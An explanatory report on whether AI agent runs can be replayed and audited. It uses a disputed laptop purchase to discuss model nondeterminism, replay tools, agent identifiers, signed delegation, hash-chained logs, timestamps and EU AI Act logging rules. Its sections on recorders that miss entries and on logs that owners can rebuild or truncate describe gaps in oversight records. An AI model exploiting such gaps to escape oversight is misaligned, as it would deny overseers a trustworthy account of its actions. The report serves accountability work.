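Providers have since withdrawn some of these controls. A user who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum in October 2025 found the seed marked as deprecated in the company's older interface and missing from the newer one. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or two related settings. Staff at the programming tool Cursor confirmed the change to temperature in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. OpenRouter also says that the setting has no effect if a developer still sends it, so a log could list a temperature that the model never used, as Khatchadourian's logs did.

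If a rerun on a hosted model differs from the log, the log may therefore still be perfectly accurate.

### How small differences add up over a run

An agent makes many model calls, and any of them can turn out differently. Suppose a run has 30 calls and each repeats with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The whole run then repeats with probability

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The laptop purchase took 40 calls, which lowers the chance of repeating them all to about 0.45. For a 90% chance of repeating all 30 calls, each call would need about a 0.9965 probability of repeating.

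The value 0.98 is illustrative, but it seems plausible given that 2.5% of maths answers changed with server load. In practice the probability will vary from call to call. An agent has little to decide when it opens a list of search results, but it may not always make the same choice between two similar offers. A run with 29 calls at 0.999 and one at 0.56 also repeats about 54% of the time, but nearly all of the uncertainty comes from one decision. An investigator can look for that decision by playing back the recording up to each step in turn and sampling the next answer several times.

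Once two runs differ, their later calls no longer have the same context, so the agent may search for different terms and get different offers. Hydari and Iqbal also note that a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. Runs that diverge can still end in the same purchase, so a test has to state whether it compares decisions or steps.

### The same decision by different steps

Khatchadourian collected 2,957 agent runs on 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and 50 invented errors in financial data. For an alert, the agent could check sanctions lists, read the customer's profile and compute a risk score before it dismissed, investigated or escalated the case. For a data error, it chose between an automatic repair, escalation and quarantine. Khatchadourian ran each case three times with hosted models and eight times with models on local machines.

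The table gives the percentage of cases in which all runs agreed. "Same tools" ignores order and repetition, while "same sequence" requires the same tool names in the same order.

| Model | Task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tools | Same sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Data errors | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
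| GPT-OSS 20B | Alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Data errors | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases but took the same sequence of steps for only 26%. In one case, a trade had a negative price. All three runs quarantined it, but only one also called the tool for alerting a human, a difference that comparing decisions alone would have missed.

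The decisions need to be compared as well as the steps. On three of the alerts, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

The number of runs affects these figures too. Suppose an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ,

which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is the same in both cases, but eight runs give it more opportunities to differ. Qwen's perfect score on the alerts is therefore more impressive than it would have been with three runs. The table still can't rank the models. The local models ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while Claude ran at Anthropic's default temperature, and all of these models are now old.

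An investigator can use similar arithmetic to decide how many reruns to make. If the agent buys from A with probability p, the chance that twenty independent reruns all end with A is p²⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.86. Twenty purchases from A in a row therefore make it unlikely that p was below 0.86, but they are quite compatible with p = 0.90. Raising this lower bound from 0.86 to 0.95 takes about sixty reruns that all end with A.

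Newer models also repeat their decisions more often than their steps. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases from the same two tasks, this time saving the arguments and results of every tool call. On average, 94–95% of the runs of a case gave its most common decision. The figure was 67–69% for the sequence of tool names, and 45–52% when the arguments and results also had to match. These averages are a less strict measure than the table above, because three runs that split two to one count as 67% here but as a failure to agree in the table.

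Some of the differences changed the evidence behind a decision. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the error in all three runs. In one run, its search of earlier repairs found nothing. In the other two, it searched for a different phrase and found a note about 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. The wording of the reason it gave to the human also varied, and a strict comparison counts that as a difference. The 45–52% therefore understates how often the agent did materially the same thing.

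A tightly scripted task leaves less room for variation. Khatchadourian also gave two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, a task in which every case required the same four lookups. In all 99 groups of eight runs with usable records, the runs matched exactly in their decision, final text and required calls, including the calls' arguments and results. A company that needs reproducible purchases might benefit more from specifying the search steps in advance than from changing the model.

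### When the recorder misses something

All of these percentages compare records, which can be incomplete. Khatchadourian tested how missing entries affect the scores. Two local models each worked through eight small bookkeeping cases three times, for 48 runs in total, and every repeat agreed perfectly. When Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call, or all the tool calls, from the records, the scores stayed perfect because the same calls were missing each time.

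A format check accepted all the damaged records. A check for required tools caught only half of them, because the other cases could be solved without tools. A comparison with a second log, which the program wrote as each tool finished, caught every deletion. But both logs came from the same process, so one fault could have damaged both. For the laptop, the merchant's order history or the bank's statement would be a more independent check.

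The September 2026 evaluation of *NovaFabric* found that an earlier version of the recorder had saved no network activity, file changes or human approvals, although it seemed to be working. The fault showed up only because the evaluation had listed in advance what each record should contain. After repairs, the records contained on average 65% of the listed kinds of evidence. The recorder could not capture some of the others, such as commands the agent ran in a separate process.

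Agreement between runs doesn't show that the result is correct either. In Khatchadourian's bookkeeping test, one model found a difference of 2,000 cents and marked it for investigation in all three runs, although the rules required it to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more.

### Rebuilding the agent's surroundings

A recorded run can be hard to repeat even without calling the model again, because the services the agent uses have their own state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this in AppWorld, a test environment where agents write code to use simulated apps for things like messages, music and payments. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of a GPT-4o agent, using fresh copies of the apps, so any difference from the original runs had to come from the apps or the program running them.

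Liu and Lu's strict check required the same printed output, the same changes to the apps' databases and the same result from AppWorld's automatic grader. With the settings declared in the archive, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When they also reset the random number generator before each of the agent's steps, 68 passed.

Most of the gap came from logins. When a user logs in, an app issues a token, a string that proves the login, and AppWorld sets the token's expiry time at random. Of the 30 runs with two or more login requests, one passed with the declared settings and 27 passed with the resets. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed output and compared only the databases and the grader's result, the gap nearly vanished, with 66 runs passing with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. When they compared only the grader's result, 70 runs passed in both cases. The remaining run never finished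 within the time limit.

The strict check is useful to an investigator who wants to continue a run from the middle, because a live agent reads the printed output and may respond to a difference there. The four runs where the two methods still gave different results under the looser check also had real differences in their stored data.

Even the strict check can miss a difference that affects later steps. Liu and Lu took one run that passed the check under both methods and ended with matching database contents. They then made both copies request a password reset with the same call. The responses matched, but the apps stored different data because their random number generators had reached different points. The difference disappeared when Liu and Lu gave both generators the same seed.

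In another test, the user's first and latest login tokens happened to be identical in one copy, so logging out with the latest token also disabled the first. A later request to add a playlist record with the first token failed in that copy but succeeded in the other.

The study covers an old version of AppWorld and a single agent, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often such problems occur elsewhere. An investigator who plays back the laptop purchase up to the checkout and lets it run live from there could still run into one, since the basket may look right even though the login has expired.

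### What a perfect playback shows

A recorder avoids these problems if it also supplies the tools' responses. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a program that sits between an agent and the network and saves all the traffic between them. It later feeds the saved traffic back to the agent with the network cut off. In 250 replays across five kinds of task, it reproduced the recorded runs perfectly, and the typical step took 98.3% less time.

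A perfect playback shows that the recording was complete enough to play the run back. It doesn't show how likely a rerun is to match, because a purchase the agent had a one-in-ten chance of making would play back just as perfectly as one it would make every time.

Strict matching of requests works well for reconstructing a run, but it is too rigid for testing a changed agent, because the replay stops even if the agent has only made two lookups in a different order. For these tests, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends replacing the tools with stand-ins that find the right answer from the call's arguments and the session's simulated state.

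Since products use the word "replay" for such different things, the guarantee has to come with the mode. The October 2026 report on *NovaFabric* gives one for each of its five:

| Mode | Executes the agent's program again? | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | A read-only view of the record |
| Semantic | No | A score for how similar recorded answers are in wording |
| Exact | No | A report on whether the run meets the conditions for repetition |
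| Mocked | Yes | Recorded answers from the model and supported tools |
| Intervention (experimental) | Yes | A run in which the user has replaced chosen model answers |

The mocked mode shows why a guarantee should include its limits. In the September evaluation, none of ten mocked replays called a live model, as promised, but only two were seen to finish. The mode replaced the model's answers but left the tools live, so the other eight tried to reach real machines and waited until the time limit.

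The current version also supplies recorded answers for some kinds of tools and stops with an error at any mismatch unless the user tells it not to. It sorts other tools by what they could change and runs those with outside effects only if the user has allowed it, which should prevent a replay from repeating the laptop purchase. The October report contains no new measurements, so it is unclear how many of the ten replays would finish now.

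### When the model is gone

A rerun also needs the original model, and some model names don't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Changelog* defines "chat-latest" as the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users, and OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for products instead. OpenAI switched the name to a new version on 24 November 2026 and says it will keep updating it. If a log from October lists only "chat-latest", an investigator who uses that name in December will be testing a different model.

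A dated model name, such as the "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" in Khatchadourian's records, identifies the version but doesn't keep it available. Providers retire old models because running them takes up hardware, and OpenAI publishes a list of those it is about to withdraw. The model that made a purchase may therefore be unavailable when someone tries to replay it.

A retired model can in principle run again if its developer keeps its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An auditor would still need Anthropic to load them, with serving software and settings close enough to the original ones, and the promise gives outsiders no right to demand this.

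Companies that use downloadable models can and should store the weight files, or at least a digital fingerprint of them, because the short names people use for local models don't identify a fixed set of weights, as Khatchadourian notes.

Without the original model, an auditor of the laptop purchase can still use the log to see whether B's offer was among the ten that reached the model, and playback to see whether the scaffold dropped it. The auditor can also check that the agent kept to the limit of 1,200 euros, that A promised delivery on Thursday, and that the note about B's late delivery was in the context. But the auditor can no longer remove that note and see whether the agent would have bought from B.

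Running the test on a newer model is a poor substitute, because models differ a lot in how they respond to sales talk. A newer model is more useful for checking the test material. If several models misread B's price the same way, the page was probably confusing.

It is better to test a model before it is retired. When a provider announces a retirement date, the company running the agent could rerun every purchase still in dispute and save the results. It could also give each model version a standard set of choices while that version is available, varying the price, the sales talk and the order of the offers. An auditor could later use those results to check whether a preference worth 90 euros was normal for that version, but not to explain a particular purchase.

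## How can a record be tied to one agent and shown to be unaltered?

An investigator who replays the laptop purchase has to trust the log. If the log came from another customer's run, or if someone changed merchant B's price in it after the complaint, even a perfect replay would reproduce the wrong events. The company that runs the agent usually keeps the log, and it may have to refund the 90 euros if its agent was at fault. The buyer therefore has good reason to ask for evidence that the log describes this purchase and that nobody has edited it.

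### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows that an agent was involved, or which agent it was. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose such labels as part of a wider plan to make agents' activity visible. The deployer, by which they mean whoever runs the agent and serves it to users, would add the labels to the agent's outputs. Anyone designing an identifier has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is.

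The label's form depends on the output. An image could carry a watermark, while a request to a bank's software could carry an extra line in its header, the technical information sent ahead of the content. Chan and colleagues suggest labelling significant actions in particular. A purchase might always qualify, and a request for computing power might qualify only above a certain amount. In the laptop dispute, labelling only purchases would not be enough, because merchant A would know that an agent had placed the order, but merchant B, whose page the agent only read, would have no label in its records.

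In a payment, the identifier could be visible to the bank, the merchant and the operator of the payment software, or to only some of them. Other agents may also need to see it, to help people spot problems that arise when agents interact. But wide visibility can hurt the principal, because a merchant that knew which model was reading its page could choose the sales pitch that works best on that model.

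An identifier can be general, showing only that some agent acted, or specific, showing which one. A general identifier would satisfy a law requiring bots to disclose that they are bots, but replay requires a specific one because an investigator has to find one run among millions. A specific identifier also needs protection against copying, since any program can write another agent's number into a header. Chan and colleagues expect that this protection may require cryptographic methods like those that already let one computer prove to another which software it is running.

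### What an agent card adds

A specific identifier is just a number by itself, so Chan and colleagues would link it to an agent card, a set of facts about the agent. The card could describe the underlying system, including its test results and earlier incidents. It could also describe the particular copy at work: who or what started it, its goal, its tools and permissions, and how long it is meant to run. Finally, it could name the user, the developers and the company supplying the computers.

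Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who receives reports that an agent is running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. In a purchase dispute, Merchant A could likewise use the card to learn which company to ask for the agent's log, which it cannot access itself.

The deployer should date each card and keep the old versions, because the current card may describe a newer model than the one that made the purchase.

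Some parts of the card should also be hidden from some readers. The shopping agent's goal is to buy a laptop for at most 1,200 euros, and if merchant A saw that limit, it could raise its price. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that cards with more information are more intrusive, and suggest that the amount should depend on the risk of the activity.

### Joining the logs

The deployer and the merchants record different parts of the purchase. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's log can provide more information about the effects of the tool itself. An investigator who wants both kinds of information has to match the logs.

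For merchant A this is easy even without an agent identifier, because the receipt has an order number. Merchant B has no order. Its web server may have recorded only that some program opened the laptop's page at 14:02. Suppose agents from the same service open that page 30 times an hour at random moments. The chance that at least one other agent opened it in the same minute is

1 − e^(−30/60) ≈ 39%.

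If B was testing two prices that day, the investigator could not tell which one this agent received. The investigator could tell if every page request had included an identifier for the run.

Agents can also start other agents. The shopping agent might give the price search to a sub-agent, which has its own context and log. If the sub-agent left B's offer out of its summary, the main agent's log would contain only the summary, and the omitted offer would appear only in the sub-agent's log. The sub-agent's identifier should therefore include or point to the identifier of the agent that started it. This depends on the deployer's cooperation because, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2024, there were no methods for detecting that an agent had created a sub-agent.

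### Signed authorisations

A digital signature can prove that a principal agreed to something, while an identifier can name the principal without proving agreement. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the text changes.

Several later proposals build on this idea, including two more led by Chan. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and let others look up information about that instance before dealing with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats such IDs as part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agent. Those systems would also tie an agent's actions to a person or company and help undo harmful actions.

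*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes the credentials more specifically, as three tokens. One would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and the third, the delegation token, would refer to both and state what the agent may do and until when. For the laptop purchase, the delegation token could authorize this agent to spend up to 1,200 euros for this buyer until midnight. A merchant could check the token's signature without asking the buyer.

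The design extends OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account with another without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to outside tools, uses OAuth as its main way of authorising access. An ordinary OAuth token shows that a program is allowed to use an account, but it doesn't have to record that the program is an AI agent or which purchase the user had in mind.

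Payment protocols make the authorisation more specific. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed statements called mandates. If the buyer is present, they sign a cart mandate with the exact items and price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the buyer first signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a price limit. The protocol is a specification that companies can adopt, whereas the three research papers are proposals.

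A cart mandate for 1,140 euros would be strong evidence that the buyer accepted A's price, and an intent mandate would show that the agent kept to its limit. Neither would show whether the buyer knew about B's offer unless the signed text mentioned it.

Standards bodies have not settled how to do all this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for advice on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Their open questions include how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof, and how to trace an action back to a human's authorisation. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as, for merchant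 A, an unknown customer's shopping agent.

Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses and says that the project is planned. NIST has since used the comments in a blog post that urges developers to build on established identity standards. The series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three colleagues (2026). In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, describes the identity systems that agents rely on as "still maturing in its use and deployment".

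### A hash chain for the laptop purchase

A log can carry the right identifier and still have been edited. A hash chain makes edits visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and different data should give a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

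In a toy version that is easy to compute by hand, an entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of (17 × its price) + (7 × the previous fingerprint). The first entry uses h₀ = 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search result: B offers the laptop at 1,050 euros | 17 × 1,050 + 7 × 0 = 17,850 | 850 |
| 2 | Page opened: A offers it at 1,140 euros | 17 × 1,140 + 7 × 850 = 25,330 | 330 |
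| 3 | Payment: 1,140 euros to A | 17 × 1,140 + 7 × 330 = 21,690 | 690 |

Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so entry 2 contains 850 and entry 3 contains 330. The last fingerprint, 690, is kept separately.

Suppose an employee changes B's price in entry 1 to 1,150 euros, so that A looks like the cheaper shop. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes 550, but entry 2 still contains 850, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. The employee can put 550 into entry 2, but that changes entry 2's fingerprint to 230, which no longer matches the one in entry 3. Updating entry 3 to match changes the final fingerprint from 690 to 990. To hide the change, the employee has to rewrite every later entry and replace the final fingerprint wherever someone has kept a copy.

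The toy function is too weak for real use because if the employee changed B's price to 2,050 euros, the fingerprint would still be 850. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. Nobody has published a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A fingerprint can reveal changes only to the data it covers. Before version 0.106, one of the fingerprints made by the recorder *NovaFabric* covered the contents of a run's files but not their names, so renaming a file did not change the fingerprint.

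### A proposed log format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) shows how a hash chain could work in a common format for agent logs. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the draft in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and revised it in August. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but the IETF's page for the March version lists no intended status and no responsible group. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

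The draft computes the link between entries as

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1)))).

JCS puts the record in a standard form, so the order of its fields doesn't change the fingerprint, which is written as 64 hex characters. Each record contains a prev_hash, so every fingerprint depends on all the earlier records, as in the toy chain. To check a log, software recomputes each link, verifies any signatures and confirms that the times never run backwards.

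Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including identifiers for the agent and the session, the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome. The model's name is optional, and there are no fields for temperature or seed. There is also no field for the principal, so the format ties an action to an agent but not to the person who authorised it. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets its own session and the parent's record must refer to it, but the draft defines no field for that reference.

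A replay needs more than this trail, because the draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in it. The record of a search contains only a fingerprint of the search terms, and the record of the reply contains only a fingerprint of the offers. Companies that want to keep the content must store it in a separate system. An investigator can then use the fingerprints to check that the stored offers are the ones the agent received. If the company has deleted the offers, they cannot be recovered from the fingerprints.

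Someone can recover predictable content from its fingerprint by computing the fingerprints of guesses until one matches. Sharif presents the fingerprints as a privacy protection and describes one of them as impossible to reverse, which is too strong for such content. For example, if someone knows everything in a payment request except the amount, and knows that it was at most 1,200 euros, there are only 120,000 possible amounts in whole cents. At the draft's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per fingerprint, trying them all takes 1.2 seconds.

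### What an intact chain leaves open

A chain covers only the entries that were logged. If the recorder never logged the search result with B's offer, the remaining entries still link correctly. *NovaFabric* is designed to let the agent continue by default when the recorder fails. That is sensible for most companies, but it can leave gaps in the log. The alternative is to stop the agent whenever logging fails, but then a full disk could block a payment.

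An entry can also be wrong when it is first written. If the scaffold recorded 1,150 euros when B's page showed 1,050, the chain preserves the mistake.

The owner of the log can also rebuild the whole chain. Sharif estimates that putting a record in standard form and computing its fingerprint takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so rewriting a chain of a million records would take less than two minutes. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. Sharif's format includes a closing record with a fingerprint of the whole session, but the owner can write a new one too.

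Signatures stop outsiders who don't have the key from rebuilding the chain, but the company that holds the key can still rebuild it. A signature also proves only that someone used a particular key, not who that person was. *NovaFabric* requires two people to approve certain changes, but before version 0.107, one of its approval procedures created a key for any new name. One person could therefore act as both approvers by entering a second name.

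### Timestamps and other outside evidence

A company that rebuilds a chain can't change copies held by others, and an outside timestamp relies on this. The recorder sends the latest fingerprint to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the log. Because each fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones, a single timestamp covers everything up to that point.

The agent's memory contains the note "B delivered late", dated March. If the note is genuine, it may explain why the agent avoided B and clear the company. But the company could have invented it after the complaint. A March timestamp on a chain that includes the note would rule that out, while a June timestamp would show only that the note existed by June.

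The August version of Sharif's draft requires a record of each refused action to be written before the action would have run, because a record written afterwards can't show that a check took place in time. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires a record to be written before every payment. But the recorder fills in the field that says "before" or "after", and the chain can't detect a false value. Comparing an outside timestamp on the approval with the bank's time for the payment would be better evidence of which came first.

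Sharif estimates that each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to obtain, so 40 separate timestamps would add two to eight seconds to a purchase that took 40 seconds, if the agent waited for each one. Timestamping only the approval and the end of the run would be much faster, but it would give less precise proof of when the entries in between were written.

The timestamping service must also be trustworthy. Anyone can set up a service and sign whatever time they like, so *NovaFabric* marks a timestamp as "unanchored" unless it traces back to a service that the person checking it has listed as trusted. A dishonest company could also have two versions of a log timestamped on the same day, then later produce whichever suits it. Sending the buyer the final fingerprint with the receipt would easily prevent this, because it would commit the company to one version before it knew whether the buyer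 would complain.

A countersignature, unlike a timestamp, has the other party confirm some of the record's content. Merchant A could sign a statement that it sold this laptop at 14:03 for 1,140 euros to the agent with this identifier. The company could not alter those details later without A's help. However, A can confirm only its own part of the purchase, and it has no reason to sign anything about B's lower price.

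### Who writes the log

In a self-reported log, the agent's own software records what the agent did. An independently captured log comes from a separate program, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests must pass through. Sharif allows self-reporting for agents whose identity no outside authority has confirmed, and recommends that other agents have a separate recorder with its own signing key. The log must then name the component that wrote each entry.

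A separate recorder can catch errors that the agent's software would repeat in its own log. If the scaffold misread B's price as 1,150 euros, a gateway's log would still contain the page as it arrived, showing 1,050. But a gateway can't record requests that bypass it or what happens inside the scaffold, such as which notes the scaffold retrieved from memory or which offers it dropped before calling the model. For replay, it is best to keep both logs and compare them.

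Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave out or change records, but this is true only if someone other than the deployer runs it. If the deployer owns both the agent and the gateway, the same employee may be able to edit both logs. Sharif's notes for developers offer a better safeguard, in which someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor, holds a second copy of the log that nobody can alter. The two copies are compared every hour or day.

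The merchants and the bank already keep logs that the deployer doesn't control. A's order history and the bank's statement can confirm the payment, and B's server log may show which price it sent to the agent. But B may have deleted its log by the time the buyer complains, its clock may be a few minutes off, and it may not want to help. A merchant can also have a reason to give a false account, for example if it showed the agent a price it no longer wants to honour.

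Logs kept by outside parties are best at confirming what was offered and paid. Only the deployer and, in part, the model's provider see the context, stored memory and reasoning trace. An early timestamp or an auditor's copy is the main protection against later changes to these records, but neither can show that the entries were true when the deployer's software wrote them.

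## What records does the EU AI Act require, and would they allow a replay?

Most of the records described so far are optional. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, requires some logging from December 2027, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants will usually be in that class. The Act does not require anyone to log the laptop purchase, because the agent that made it is not high-risk. Even with a high-risk agent, a company could record everything the Act specifies and still be unable to replay a run.

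### The logging rule

The main rule is in Article 12. High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*. They must be able to record events relevant to three purposes, with a level of traceability that suits their intended use. The Act doesn't define "event" or list events that every system must record.

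The first purpose is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification. Article 79 limits "risk" to risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so paying 90 euros too much for a laptop would not count. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Replacing an agent's model might qualify.

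The other two purposes are to help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. In the Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional use.

All this concerns how a system performs in general, and a log that is good for monitoring can be useless for a replay. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hiring system that starts to reject candidates from one region. A company needs each applicant's region and result to notice the pattern, but an investigator who wants to find out why the agent rejected one applicant needs the CV as the model received it, along with the instructions and everything else in the context.

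Article 12 is specific about only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

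Even this list is too short for a full replay. Suppose a camera in a station compares 10,000 faces with a police database and reports three matches. The list covers the three images that led to matches but not the other 9,997, which would include any wanted person the system missed. It also omits the model version and how similar two faces must be for the system to report a match.

Article 12 regulates what a system is able to record, but is less clear about whether a deployer may switch the recording off. The word "automatic" suggests that logging should run without anyone starting it. The provider can settle this in the instructions for use, which must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs where relevant. Deployers must follow those instructions.

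### How long the logs must last

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both allow exceptions under other laws, especially data-protection law. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

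Some compliance guides add requirements that are not in the Act. One of them, agentliability-eu.pages.dev, gives a minimum log retention period of one year for deployers that exercise public authority and cites Article 26(5). The retention rule is in Article 26(6), which does not set a longer minimum for public bodies.

Providers and deployers only have to keep logs under their control. If a hiring agent runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor may control nearly all the logs, while the employer receives only a ranking of candidates. If the vendor rents the model from another company, that company may hold records that neither the vendor nor the employer can see, such as a message its server added to the context.

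Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allowed fines for breaching this duty. But Article 25 covers only what the provider needs to comply, and Article 12 does not clearly require logging the model's full input.

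The Act requires documents about the system to be kept much longer than its logs. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Suppose an employer's agent rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028 and the applicant complains in August. The log may have been deleted as early as 10 July, unless the system's purpose required keeping it longer. The documentation would still show how the provider designed and tested the agent, but not what the agent read about this applicant.

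### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of them, including the logging rules. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It is 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule.

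Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before then. If a vendor launches a hiring agent in November 2027, an employer could buy it in 2029 and neither would have to keep logs under the Act, as long as the design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

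Few agents stay the same for two years, because vendors regularly replace the model, add tools and rewrite the standing instructions. The exemption may therefore matter less for an agent than for a lift. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, since different models can make very different choices when given the same offers. Rewording one instruction probably would not count, although it can also change an agent's decisions.

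### Four agents

The Act classifies systems by what they are for, and being an agent does not make a system high-risk. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, but the entry creates no logging duty. The annex lists codes for types of AI technology, which organisations applying to assess high-risk systems use to specify the types they want to assess.

A hiring agent that reads CVs, looks up former employers and ranks the applicants is high-risk under Annex III, which covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6 exempts some systems with minor roles, such as one that only converts applications into a standard format, but never a system that profiles people. The vendor would normally be the provider and the employer the deployer.

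An employer could also give the same task to a general-purpose agent that its vendor never intended for hiring. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). A personnel manager who types "rank these forty applicants" into an office assistant might therefore make the employer responsible for building a compliant logging system, which the employer could hardly do.

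**A credit agent.** Annex III also covers systems that evaluate whether a person is creditworthy, except those used to detect financial fraud. An agent that decides whether someone can afford a loan is high-risk, but one that assesses a company's credit is not, because the category covers only natural persons. The agents in Khatchadourian's tests, which sorted alerts about suspicious transactions, would also fall outside this category. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the possible effects on fundamental rights before using them, but that assessment is not a record of any run.

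**A consumer's shopping agent.** Annex III does not cover buying a laptop, so Article 12 does not apply to the agent. The buyer is also not a deployer, because the purchase is personal, but this removes only the user's duties. If the system were high-risk, its provider would still have to build in logging and retain the logs it controls. If the buyer had asked to pay in instalments, the lender might have used a high-risk system to check their credit. The Act would then require logs of the credit check but not of the agent's choice between merchants.

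A company that sends an agent to buy fifty laptops is a deployer, because this is professional use. But it has no duty to log under Article 12, even if the order is worth 57,000 euros, because buying goods is not in Annex III. That could change if the company asked the agent to find a freelance designer, because Annex III's employment category includes access to self-employment, and evaluating the candidates would be close to recruitment.

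The Act focuses most on decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. That focus is sensible for a law about safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves out most of the buying, booking and negotiating that agents do for their principals. Those principals depend on contracts, other laws and whatever records the companies decide to keep.

### After a serious incident

The Act has further rules for serious incidents, in which an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a hiring agent illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, that could count as a serious incident.

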